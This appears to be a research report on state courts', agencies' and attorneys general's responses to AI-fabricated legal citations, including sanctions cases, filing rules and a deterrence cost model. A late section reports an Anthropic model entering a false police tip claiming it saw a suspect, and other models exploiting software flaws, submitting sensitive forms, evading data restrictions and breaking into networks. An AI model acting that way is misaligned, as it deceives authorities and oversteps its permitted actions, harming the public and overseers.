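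The Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders on 28 May 2026. *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) adds a fourth statement to the three that every signer already makes by filing a document. The signer now also represents that the cited legal authorities exist and are accurately cited. A judge can sanction a signer on a party's request or independently, but must first give the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The possible sanctions are reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, legal fees "or other sanctions". Seven justices agreed to the amendment without consulting the public first, and the court took comments until 11 August.

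The older promise that there are good grounds for a document applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation, and the lawyer's honesty can affect only the sanction. The rule gives judges no guidance on choosing between a reprimand and dismissal, so it makes the duty uniform across Florida but not the penalties.

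A companion order, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), bars lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements by any means. The chief justice called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. Courts may still warn the public about AI and regulate their own employees' use of it.

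### California's rules for courts and lawyers

California first regulated its own courts' use of generative AI. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, adopted *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) on 18 July 2025. The amendment gave every state court until 15 December to ban generative AI for its judges and staff or adopt a policy on its use. A policy must keep confidential information out of public AI systems, forbid unlawful discrimination, and require users to take reasonable steps to correct hallucinations and remove biased content. The court must label a published work only if it consists entirely of AI output, so adding one human sentence may be enough to avoid the label. Most of the 58 county trial courts chose to allow generative AI, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026).

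The mandatory rule, 10.430, covers material such as a court's AI-written leaflets, but it does not apply to judges when they are deciding cases. A separate standard, 10.80, covers that work, but it is advisory and uses "should" throughout. It recommends that judges verify AI material, including anything other people prepare for them, and consider whether to disclose its use.

One draft of Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that legislators removed the requirement. The final bill only orders the Judicial Council to revisit the standard in public.

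Both houses passed the bill with no votes against it, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose it for every document they submit to a court and to take reasonable steps to verify its output. It also amends section 128.7, the signature rule, to require that a responsible lawyer has "personally verified" every citation in a court paper. The wording in an earlier draft was "personally read and verified". Without the word "read", a lawyer might argue that confirming in a database that a case exists is enough. That check would catch *Pell* but miss a false quotation from a real case.

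The new duties apply only to lawyers. Self-represented litigants, who account for most recorded errors, still make only the general certification that section 128.7 already required. Local rules may add duties. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who uses generative AI for court material to check it for hallucinations, and require disclosure of AI content in ex parte material, which one side submits without the other taking part.

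The State Bar's change to its candour rule is still a proposal. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the Bar to consider moving its practical guidance on AI into the binding conduct rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to rule 3.3, on candour towards courts, saying that candour includes verifying that cited authorities exist and that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The comment would cover all three kinds of error, whether a person or a machine made them. The Bar left it unchanged after a first public consultation and held a second that ended on 6 August. In early December, the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed the AI amendments for consultation again, with a deadline of 12 January 2027.

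### New York's policy for judges and its advice on filers

New York also started with its own workforce. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in October 2025 and covers judges and other court employees. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they may use only approved tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, and only for court work. They must take training and review AI text closely for errors and bias. They may not put confidential information into a system unless it runs on a private model, and a judge may not use AI to decide a case. That last rule is stricter than California's standard, which lets judges use AI on decisions if they take care. PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025) reported that California, Delaware, Illinois and Arizona already had similar guidelines.

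The New York State Unified Court System then addressed filers in its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, makes it court policy that judges should neither prohibit the use of AI in preparing papers nor require people to disclose it. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, an advisory committee had argued that existing duties to review papers for accuracy plainly cover AI-assisted ones.

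Judges may still write their own rules, but Part 161 encourages them to adopt a model rule. Under the model rule, a person who uses AI and signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Unlike Florida's order, Part 161 does not expressly cancel local disclosure rules such as Justice Weinmann's, so some of New York's differing local rules may survive.

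Some New York legislators want to require a disclosure that the state's court system considers unnecessary. According to Paykin, bill A.8546 would require every AI-assisted filing to include a separate affidavit disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a human had verified the result.

### How many states have rules

Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* has the largest count. As of 21 July 2026, it labelled 161 entries as requiring disclosure or verification, 402 as suggesting caution and five as prohibiting AI. These totals don't show how many rules exist or how many states have them, because the tracker covers federal as well as state courts and includes decisions in individual cases. For example, Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, wrote one disclosure rule in October 2025 and soon applied it in two cases, and the tracker labels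 all three documents "requires disclosure".

The totals also combine statewide rules with individual judges' orders, so only a minimum count by state is possible. As of 5 December 2026, at least three states had adopted a statewide rule or policy for people who file court papers.

| Position on court filings | States |
|---|---|
| Statewide rule or policy in force | Florida, New York |
| Statewide rule enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | California |
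| Statewide rule proposed; local orders exist | Texas |
| Local rules on record | Ohio |

The Texas Judicial Branch (2026) published a rewritten Rule 13 aimed at fabricated authorities, quotations and holdings, whether or not AI produced them. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* still described the rewrite as a proposal. An April 2025 list from the National Center for State Courts includes local orders from several Texas courts, county-level rules in Ohio, and interim rules from Utah, dated October 2023, that appear to be statewide.

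The other states cannot safely be divided into "local rules only" and "no rules", because a standing order may appear only on one county judge's web page and be missing from national lists. Harvard law student Elizabeth Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* tries to fill such gaps with an AI agent that searches court websites every week. Guo checks the results by hand and warns that some court sites block automated access.

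### One brief in three states

Suppose Ward files the tenant's brief, with its invented case, false quotation and misrepresented decision on shop leases, in a trial court in January 2027. The brief would break different rules in each state.

| | Florida | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Ward disclose the chatbot? | No, and no court may require it | Not under state policy, but her judge may have a rule | Yes |
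| Invented case | Breach, whatever she believed | Breach of the model rule if her judge adopted it; otherwise Part 130 applies | Breach, because she did not verify it |
| False quotation | Probably a breach | Probably a breach of the model rule | Breach if she did not verify the citation |
| Misrepresented case | Unclear | Unclear under the model rule | Breach if she did not verify the citation |
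| She corrects the brief within 21 days | Judge may still sanction her | Judge may still sanction her | No sanction under section 128.7 |

Some answers are uncertain because of the wording. A real decision with the right volume and page number might count as "accurately cited" even if the brief misstates its holding, and it is not "fabricated or fictitious." Texas's proposal avoids the problem by explicitly mentioning false holdings.

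The last row shows that the outcome can depend on procedure. California's rule, unlike the federal one, gives 21 days to correct the paper even when the judge raised the problem, so Ward could avoid a fine there but not necessarily in Florida. She might still be disciplined for not disclosing the chatbot.

California's rule governs the lawyer's conduct, while Florida's governs the accuracy of the filing. If Ward's assistant had checked every citation perfectly and Ward had checked none, she would have broken California's rule but not Florida's. If she had checked carefully but missed one false case, she would have broken Florida's rule but perhaps not California's.

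If the tenant had filed the brief herself, Florida would hold her to the same representation as a lawyer, and New York's model rule would also cover her. California's disclosure and personal verification duties would not apply to her, but a judge could still find her inquiry unreasonable.

### Disclosure or certification

Disclosure rules are meant to show judges which briefs to double-check and to keep a visible line between human and machine writing, according to NPR's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The first aim makes sense while AI use is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 briefs disclosed AI use and contained 20 of the 25 invented cases, a clerk could find most of the invented cases by checking only those 100. Disclosure may also encourage candour. In a 2025 federal case in New York, a self-represented man stated 17 times that he was using ChatGPT. His paper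 contained false citations and quotations, but the judge declined to sanction him, partly because he had been open about it.

Joe Patrice, senior editor of the legal news site Above the Law, expects labelling rules to become useless. He told NPR that companies are building AI into almost all the software lawyers use, so careful lawyers would have to label everything. If 950 of 1,000 briefs carried a label, a clerk would save almost no time by reading only those.

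A narrower rule that covers only text drafted by a chatbot could delay this, but filers would then have to work out what counts as drafting. Judge Broderick requires disclosure for "preparation" and an additional certificate for "drafting", but no certificate for research. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes a local order with a chart showing when disclosure is required. Some rules also treat Lexis and Westlaw more leniently than other AI tools, which Guo notes may disadvantage people who cannot afford those services. The AI tools from Lexis and Westlaw also make errors.

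Disclosure rules also depend on the honesty of the people most likely to misuse AI. Several lawyers denied using AI in cases where state courts sanctioned them, and judges often cannot prove otherwise. In a July 2025 case that Ropes & Gray summarises, a New York trial judge could not confirm one side's claim that the other had used AI and did not pursue the matter.

Certification avoids that problem because the judge has to establish only that the case does not exist. It also covers quotations invented by a careless assistant, and it will still make sense when every brief involves AI. This makes it the better rule for checking citations. Disclosure still has some value for other purposes, such as protecting confidential information or telling clients what they are paying for, but a label on a court filing is an indirect way to do either.

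The Texas Lawbook called a proposed federal appeals court certification rule largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about compliance that distract from the case. The criticism is fair where a certificate only repeats the existing signature rule. Florida's certificate goes further by removing sincere belief as an excuse. It may also reduce side disputes, since a judge can more easily decide whether a cited case exists than whether a lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. Neither kind of rule helps if the signer does not read it, and these arguments do not settle whether such rules reduce errors.

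### Checking the other side's citations

Judges increasingly expect opposing lawyers to catch false citations too. In *Noland*, the court refused fees to lawyers who had not reported the other side's fabrications. April Dawson, a law professor at North Carolina Central University who began following the trend after that case, told the ABA Journal in *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that judges have since used stronger language. In November 2025, a Minnesota trial judge in *Nuvola v. Wright* found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the nonexistent cases his opponent cited. The judge held that lawyers must do a "basic cite-check" of the cases the other side relies on, but did not sanction the lawyer, because his own citations were real.

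A California dispute over a pet dog had a harsher result. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, and his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing it. His own lawyer did not notice and cited the same cases in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed because the judge had relied on fake law. In March 2026 the appeal court agreed that this was an error, but held that he had lost the right to challenge it because his lawyer had not objected and had put the cases in the order herself.

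Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is a "slippery slope". He argues that the usual rules on signatures and candour concern what lawyers themselves file or say. His objection does not cover Torres's lawyer, who submitted the false cases herself. It applies better to *Nuvola*, but the judge in that case only criticised the lawyer. Wilkinson also accepts that a court disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse that lawyer relief, which is close to what happened in *Noland*.

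Denying fees is easier to defend than imposing a fine. Section 128.7 requires California judges to consider whether a party seeking sanctions "has exercised due diligence", and a lawyer who never looked up a fake case has a weak claim to be reimbursed for exposing it. Dawson argues that lawyers should read the cases their opponents cite anyway, as part of representing their clients well.

The expectation still costs clients money for a problem they did not cause, because a lawyer has to read the decision to catch a misrepresented case. Self-represented opponents may not have access to a legal database. When neither side has a lawyer, the judge has to do the checking.

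## How state agencies have responded

State agencies decide many disputes before they reach a court, including claims over workplace injuries, tax bills and suspended driving licences. An agency employee called an administrative law judge usually hears the evidence, and some filers submit the same kind of invented citations in these hearings as in court. Agencies can also publish their own AI errors, write rules about AI, sue the companies that make it, or receive false information from it.

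### Agencies as tribunals

California's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board reviews decisions about workplace injuries. In its 2026 decision *Gilberto Lopez Mendoza vs. SWI Finishing, Inc*, an employer had asked it to reconsider a ruling that a worker had filed a claim in time. The employer's lawyer, Ali Vassigh, cited two cases on the time limit, and the administrative law judge who had made the ruling looked them up on Lexis. The first, *Olson*, did not exist at the volume and page Vassigh gave, and a real case of that name concerned other issues. The second, *Reynolds*, was real, but in it the California Supreme Court had refused to let an employer use the time limit against a worker.

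Vassigh admitted that the false citations came from ChatSOC, a chatbot attached to the workers' compensation reference work *Sullivan on Comp*. He had also sworn under penalty of perjury that the petition was true, which the board said concerned it more than the use of AI.

The board can fine a filer up to $2,500 for "bad-faith actions or tactics", and its rules count misstating the law as one of those tactics. The board held that filing a sworn document that misrepresents facts or law is enough, on its face, to justify a sanction. It can therefore penalise a careless lawyer, as California's courts can.

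In December 2025 the board warned the employer, its insurer, the claims administrator, Vassigh and his firm that it might impose the full $2,500. It fined only Vassigh and his firm, and only $1,000. It explained that they had admitted full responsibility and apologised, that Vassigh had taken a course on AI, and that the firm had introduced new checks and training. For later cases, it suggested weighing how careful the filer was, any harm or delay, and how far a sanction is needed to deter more misconduct.

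Vassigh said that ChatSOC had supplied four bad cases, so the fine was $250 for each, about half the rate in *Alvarez* and *Schlichter*. Candour seems to explain the difference. The legal limit does not, because it allowed up to $625 a case. The board made the discount for candour much more explicit than California's appeal judges had. The limit would matter more for a brief like Mostafavi's, because a court fined him $10,000 for its false quotations.

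The board had already sanctioned another firm in 2025, in *Sedano v. Live Action General Engineering*. WorkCompCentral, a trade news service, reports that the board made no finding that the firm had used AI, although the judge thought the formatting, syntax and types of errors strongly suggested it. In both cases the board treated the false statement as the offence, so denying AI use would not have helped.

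California's Public Employment Relations Board handles labour disputes in the public sector. *A Cautionary Tale From PERB* (2025), which the law firm Mastagni Law wrote for its union readers, describes a dispute over whether student residential assistants at California State University count as employees. The university's brief relied on a real federal appeal decision from 1981 and attributed to it the view that such work is "primarily educational rather than economic in nature". The decision does not contain those words, and the brief cited pages beyond the decision's last page.

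The university blamed misnumbered pages and quotation marks mistakenly put around paraphrases. The administrative law judge replied that the errors changed what the cited case had decided, in the university's favour. By mid-December, the judge had struck the whole brief, which the university had filed on 3 November 2025.

**Tax and licensing bodies.** The Minnesota Tax Court is part of the state's executive branch, despite its name. In May 2025 it found that lawyers for Wright County had broken the state's version of Rule 11 by citing one fabricated case and misrepresenting another case and two legal rules, according to Charlotin. The court imposed no fine but referred the lawyers to the board that disciplines lawyers. In July 2025, in a case before Iowa's attorney disciplinary board, a lawyer's motion was stricken because it cited one fabricated case. Charlotin lists no payment.

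In Texas, the State Office of Administrative Hearings hears disputes from many agencies, including cases about utilities, the environment, special education and driving licences. Its *Advisory of the Chief Administrative Law Judge* (2025) concludes that the office's existing rules are enough. Anyone who signs a filing certifies having made a "reasonable inquiry", and the advisory treats an unchecked AI citation as a breach of that certification, whether the signer is a lawyer, another kind of advocate or a self-represented litigant.

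Under the advisory, a judge may then give the filing no weight, exclude evidence, refuse some of what the party asked for, or treat disputed facts as admitted. The only payment listed is the cost of discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing. A Texan who contests a licence suspension without a lawyer would not face a fine under these rules, but could lose the case if the judge treated the disputed facts as admitted.

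| Tribunal | Who filed | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, *Lopez Mendoza* | Employer's lawyer | False citations, misrepresented case | $1,000, from a maximum of $2,500 |
| California Public Employment Relations Board | State university | False quotations, misrepresented case | Brief struck |
| Minnesota Tax Court | County's lawyers | 1 fabricated case, 3 misrepresentations | No fine; disciplinary referral |
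| Iowa Attorney Disciplinary Board | Lawyer | 1 fabricated case | Motion struck |

Some of this variation comes from differences in legal powers. A Texas hearings judge could not have imposed the Californian fine, and a Californian board that can charge at most $2,500 cannot match an appeal court's penalties. The responses of Minnesota's tax court and California's labour board are harder to compare, because losing a brief hurts the client, who in that case could have supervised its own lawyers, while a disciplinary referral affects only the lawyers and may not lead to any discipline.

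### A federal comparison

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, hears companies' protests about how federal agencies award contracts. Many of these companies appear without a lawyer. In *Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, LLC* (7 May 2025), GAO gave an early warning about false citations. Charlotin records that the company's representative, who was not a lawyer, had relied on a mixture of public tools, AI platforms and secondary summaries. GAO dismissed the protest because the government had already cancelled the disputed order, and warned that future filers might face sanctions.

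The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned the Las Vegas company Oready about its citations on 13 August, but the company did not take the warning seriously. On 25 September, GAO dismissed a group of Oready's protests as an abuse of the process because the company had repeatedly cited decisions that did not exist or misrepresented real ones (GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025)). No statute listed that penalty. GAO relied on what slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) call an "inherent right" to impose sanctions, similar to the inherent power of a court.

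GAO has therefore moved from warnings to dismissal, but only against one company that kept offending. Washington Technology (2025) reports that GAO declined to use the same power in eight other cases with fabricated citations. It still decides most such protests on other grounds. JD Supra's *Beware the "Hallmarks" of AI* describes an early 2026 decision in which GAO spent the last three pages on nonexistent authorities but dismissed the protest because it stated no legally sufficient basis. In August 2026, GAO ruled on a protest from a company that had repeatedly misnamed the files in its bid. The citations looked AI-generated, but GAO dismissed the protest because it gave no factual grounds (Washington Technology's *File-naming blunders doomed MAPS protest, not ambiguities* (2026)).

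*Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, counted 12 GAO protests with misuse of generative AI, all of which GAO had denied or dismissed for reasons such as lateness. Companies that file weak protests may be more likely to rely on a chatbot, so most of these protests would probably have failed anyway. GAO therefore loses little by warning first and punishing later.

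A single body with one set of officials can apply such a sequence to everyone, but the states have no equivalent. A person warned by Minnesota's tax court can make the same mistake before another Minnesota agency, whose judge may never hear about the first one.

### Agencies as authors

In October 2024, the Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* reported that Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had used generative AI to draft a proposed policy on mobile phones in schools. The department's document cited academic studies that do not exist and did not disclose the use of AI. Its links led to unrelated work, including a paper called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

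According to Fisher Phillips' *Education Officials Learn Dangers of AI*, officials changed the online document after a news outlet asked about the studies. A spokesperson said the citations were "placeholders" that staff had meant to replace. Bishop said she had asked the AI to find additional sources, and had noticed and corrected the errors before the state school board met. The Alaska Beacon found that some errors remained in the second version.

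Fahim Farivar, the California lawyer in *Shayan*, also blamed "placeholders" but was still fined $7,500. However, he had signed a court paper and his opponents checked it, whereas the Alaskan correction depended on a reporter clicking the links.

An older failure in Michigan did far more harm, although it did not involve generative AI. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits fraudulently, often with no human review. When the agency later checked about 22,000 of these decisions, it found no fraud in 93% of them. By then it had demanded repayment and heavy penalties from many of the people in those cases.

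Michigan changed its law so that its Unemployment Insurance Agency can no longer find fraud solely because a computer flagged a discrepancy in someone's reported income. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the people affected could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. The reform applied only to one type of decision in one agency, and the compensation came seven years after the automated decisions ended.

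Charlotin's database lists only rulings, so it omits Alaska's policy draft. The known cases of agency error therefore come from reporters, law firm newsletters and what agencies choose to publish, and they are even less representative than the court cases. Two of the four tribunals in the table are Californian, possibly only because California's labour and injury lawyers write more about their cases. Nobody can use these examples to calculate how often agencies make AI errors or to rank the states by how well they correct them.

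### Agencies as rule-makers

When the Californian labour judge struck the university's brief, the judge cited the university's own AI guidelines for the principle that a lawyer must verify content. The university's lawyers had filed the false quotations even though this guidance was already in place. Such staff guidance resembles the policies that California and New York have adopted for court employees, and it relies on the person who uses the AI to check its output.

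The Texas hearings office similarly requires filers to confirm every citation, quotation and fact "independently through human effort". The advisory does not explain how to correct a mistake discovered after filing. In the California injury case, by contrast, the board accepted Vassigh's later admission as an amendment to his petition, which gives lawyers there some reason to admit errors.

Texas administrative law judges have also noticed people apparently reading out AI-generated answers during hearings. The advisory says this breaks the witness's oath, because a witness must speak from personal knowledge. It lets judges ask witnesses to swear that they are not using AI or other live help.

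Utah uses a different method, in which a second person can catch an AI's mistake before it takes effect. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement.

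Utah's first agreement on prescriptions allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew them. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the AI could renew prescriptions without prior review, and about 10% of renewals were checked at random.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample.

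These thresholds limit what the state can learn. If the AI makes a serious mistake with a share *p* of patients, the chance that a physician sees none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 3% error rate and 100 patients, that is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first stage, an error rate above 3% would be unlikely, but a rate of 1% would remain plausible. Finding none among 500 patients would lower the bound to about 0.6%, assuming that the physicians catch every mistake. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 could easily go unnoticed in both stages. Acne creams are therefore a cautious place to start, because rare mistakes with them should do less damage than rare mistakes with stronger drugs.

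The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also covers liability for errors. It runs for 12 months from the product's launch. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and it must show the office those terms before launch. Nolla must also report to the office, which can have outside auditors check the results. Injured patients keep the right to sue under any law that the agreement does not expressly waive.

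A company in this position has reasons to look for its own errors that a lawyer who has filed a bad brief does not. Having professionals review each case is also expensive. Physicians can review 500 acne cases, but no agency could hire enough lawyers to approve every document before it is filed.

### Attorneys general as enforcers

When a court or tribunal penalises an AI error, it penalises the user. In the California injury case, the board fined Vassigh and his firm, and the chatbot's publisher was not a party. State attorneys general can take legal action against the companies that make AI tools.

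On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The central charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also say the company falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". This allegation is the closest to the problem of false citations that judges see.

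The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it will work with the states on industry-wide rules.

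Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Texas sued both in late October under its consumer protection laws (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

The attorneys general have been more coordinated than the judges. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman to complain about an experimental model that had broken into several computer networks. Eight of the ten states that have sued had signed that letter. Utah's attorney general also signed it, two months before another part of Utah's government approved the acne pilot. These positions are compatible because the attorneys general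 objected to a model running without reasonable controls, and the pilot is an attempt to design such controls.

The suits could also produce better evidence of consistency than any set of sanctions orders, because ten state courts will consider similar allegations about one company's conduct, though not under identical law. Montana has added a claim under its privacy statute, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states have a strong bargaining position if they stay together, because Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

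### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a false tip in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

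The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide detectives. The police do not seem to have recognised it as AI-generated, and they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had taken 72 days to notice the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to report it. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

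This false statement resembles the invented witnesses in *Sandoval*, the New Mexico murder appeal, but in that case the justices could punish the lawyer who had filed the brief. In Philadelphia no person had written, signed or sent the tip, and the police responded only with a public statement. Philadelphia's police are a city force, so the incident is weak evidence of how Pennsylvania's state agencies would have reacted.

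State agencies have had similar experiences, but the public cannot see how they responded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every agency, but it did not name them, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

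## Whether sanctions deter

Courts penalise AI errors partly for deterrence, which means preventing later misconduct by the person penalised or by others who hear about the penalty. Rule 11 covers both, because it limits a sanction to what will "deter repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others similarly situated". A fine on Ward deters her if it leads her to check her next brief, and it deters a lawyer in another town if he reads about it and checks his own.

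The theory behind the rule, as Rodriguez describes it, is that a rational person weighs the benefit of breaking a rule against the likely punishment. Punishment deters more when it is more certain, more severe and quicker. The benefit of not checking an AI draft is mostly saved time, so we can roughly estimate whether the threat of punishment outweighs it.

### What an unchecked draft costs

Suppose Ward has a chatbot's draft with 20 citations and is deciding whether to check them before she files. If she worries only about fines, the expected penalty for not checking is

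*h* × *p* × *q* × *s*

where *h* is the chance that the draft contains a fabrication, *p* is the chance that someone catches it, *q* is the chance that the judge then fines her, and *s* is the size of the fine.

| Factor | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.2 | If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented, a draft with 20 has an 18% chance of at least one |
| *p* | 0.5 | A guess, because nobody counts the errors that escape notice |
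| *q* | 0.185 | Share of US cases from 2025 in Charlotin's database that record a fine |
| *s* | $3,000 | Median sum in the database's US entries for lawyers |

The result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.185 × $3,000 = $55.50. Checking costs Ward $500 if she spends five minutes on each citation and could bill that time at $300 an hour, so a lawyer who thought only about fines would not check.

Changing the inputs changes the estimate, but not enough to reverse that conclusion. The 18.5% rate includes self-represented litigants. Vaquill's figures for lawyers alone give 27%, which raises the expected fine to about $81. The estimate should also use the mean instead of the median, since a few very large awards pull the mean well above the median.

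Fines are only one of the costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 federal cases of AI errors in the first quarter of 2026 and described four in which lawyers had to pay a total of more than $225,000 in legal fees. That averages about $1,000 per case across all 220. In 2025, 11.3% of the US cases led to a disciplinary referral. The table relies on two guesses, that one referral in ten ends in a suspension costing the lawyer $75,000 and that a lawyer who is caught loses an average of $5,000 in future work.

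| Consequence | Average cost once caught | Expected cost of not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $555 | $55.50 |
| Opponent's legal fees | $1,020 | $102 |
| Suspension after a referral | $850 | $85 |
| Lost work and reputation | $5,000 | $500 |
| Total | $7,425 | about $740 |

*The fine and fee rows overlap slightly, because Charlotin's penalty column includes some fee awards.*

On these figures, checking is worth the time, mainly because of the risk to reputation. Reputational loss would outweigh the other three costs combined even if the average lawyer lost only $2,500 of work, little more than eight hours of billing. A case from Massachusetts suggests that losses on this scale are realistic. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers $5,000 in total over eight invented cases. In May 2026 a Massachusetts state judge refused to let one of the three lawyers, T. Michael Morgan,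 appear in a case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the Wyoming case (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

The chance of being caught, *p*, matters even more than reputation because it multiplies every cost in the table. Doubling all fines would add $55.50 to Ward's expected cost, while raising *p* from 0.5 to 1 would add about $740. This supports making opposing lawyers check citations, as the Minnesota judge in *Nuvola* wanted. He wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense", according to the ABA Journal.

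Better AI, by contrast, weakens the incentive to check. If *h* fell from 0.2 to 0.02, Ward's total expected cost would fall to about $74, and skipping the check would save money again. Fewer briefs would contain fabrications, but lawyers would have less reason to look for the ones that remained.

Self-represented litigants have no licence or legal practice to lose, so most of the table does not apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases over a year in which New York state judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved people without lawyers, and the judges did not impose big fines on them. At the $100 that Guo paid in Ohio, the expected fine would be under $2, and losing the case is a larger threat to these litigants.

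A fine of any size can deter only filers who know the risk and think about it. Schwartz took ChatGPT for a search engine, and Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent sources. Such people can still learn from news of a sanction that chatbots invent cases, but a court could teach them that without punishing anyone.

### Fines became rarer as cases multiplied

The yearly US figures come from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026), written for the Maryland State Bar Association. She drew them from Charlotin's database on 27 July 2026.

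| Year | US cases | Fines | Disciplinary referrals | Self-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | | | |
| 2024 | 37 | | | |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (18.5%) | 59 (11.3%) | 308 (59%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 (8.7%) | 21 (3.1%) | 405 (61%) |

In Langham's enforcement figures, the share of cases with a fine fell by more than half, and the share with a referral fell by almost three quarters. These declines suggest that enforcement eased, although she reads the figures as a continuing crackdown and says that judges have lost patience.

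Part of the fall probably comes from pending cases. If a judge orders a lawyer to show cause in June and imposes a fine in September, the case counts in July as one without a fine. The cases from 2025 had at least seven months to reach an outcome. But for pending cases to explain the whole fall in fines, about 355 of the 668 cases, or 53%, would have to be undecided. To explain the fall in referrals, about 480 would have to be. No single number of pending cases can explain both falls, unless judges decide on referrals much later than on fines.

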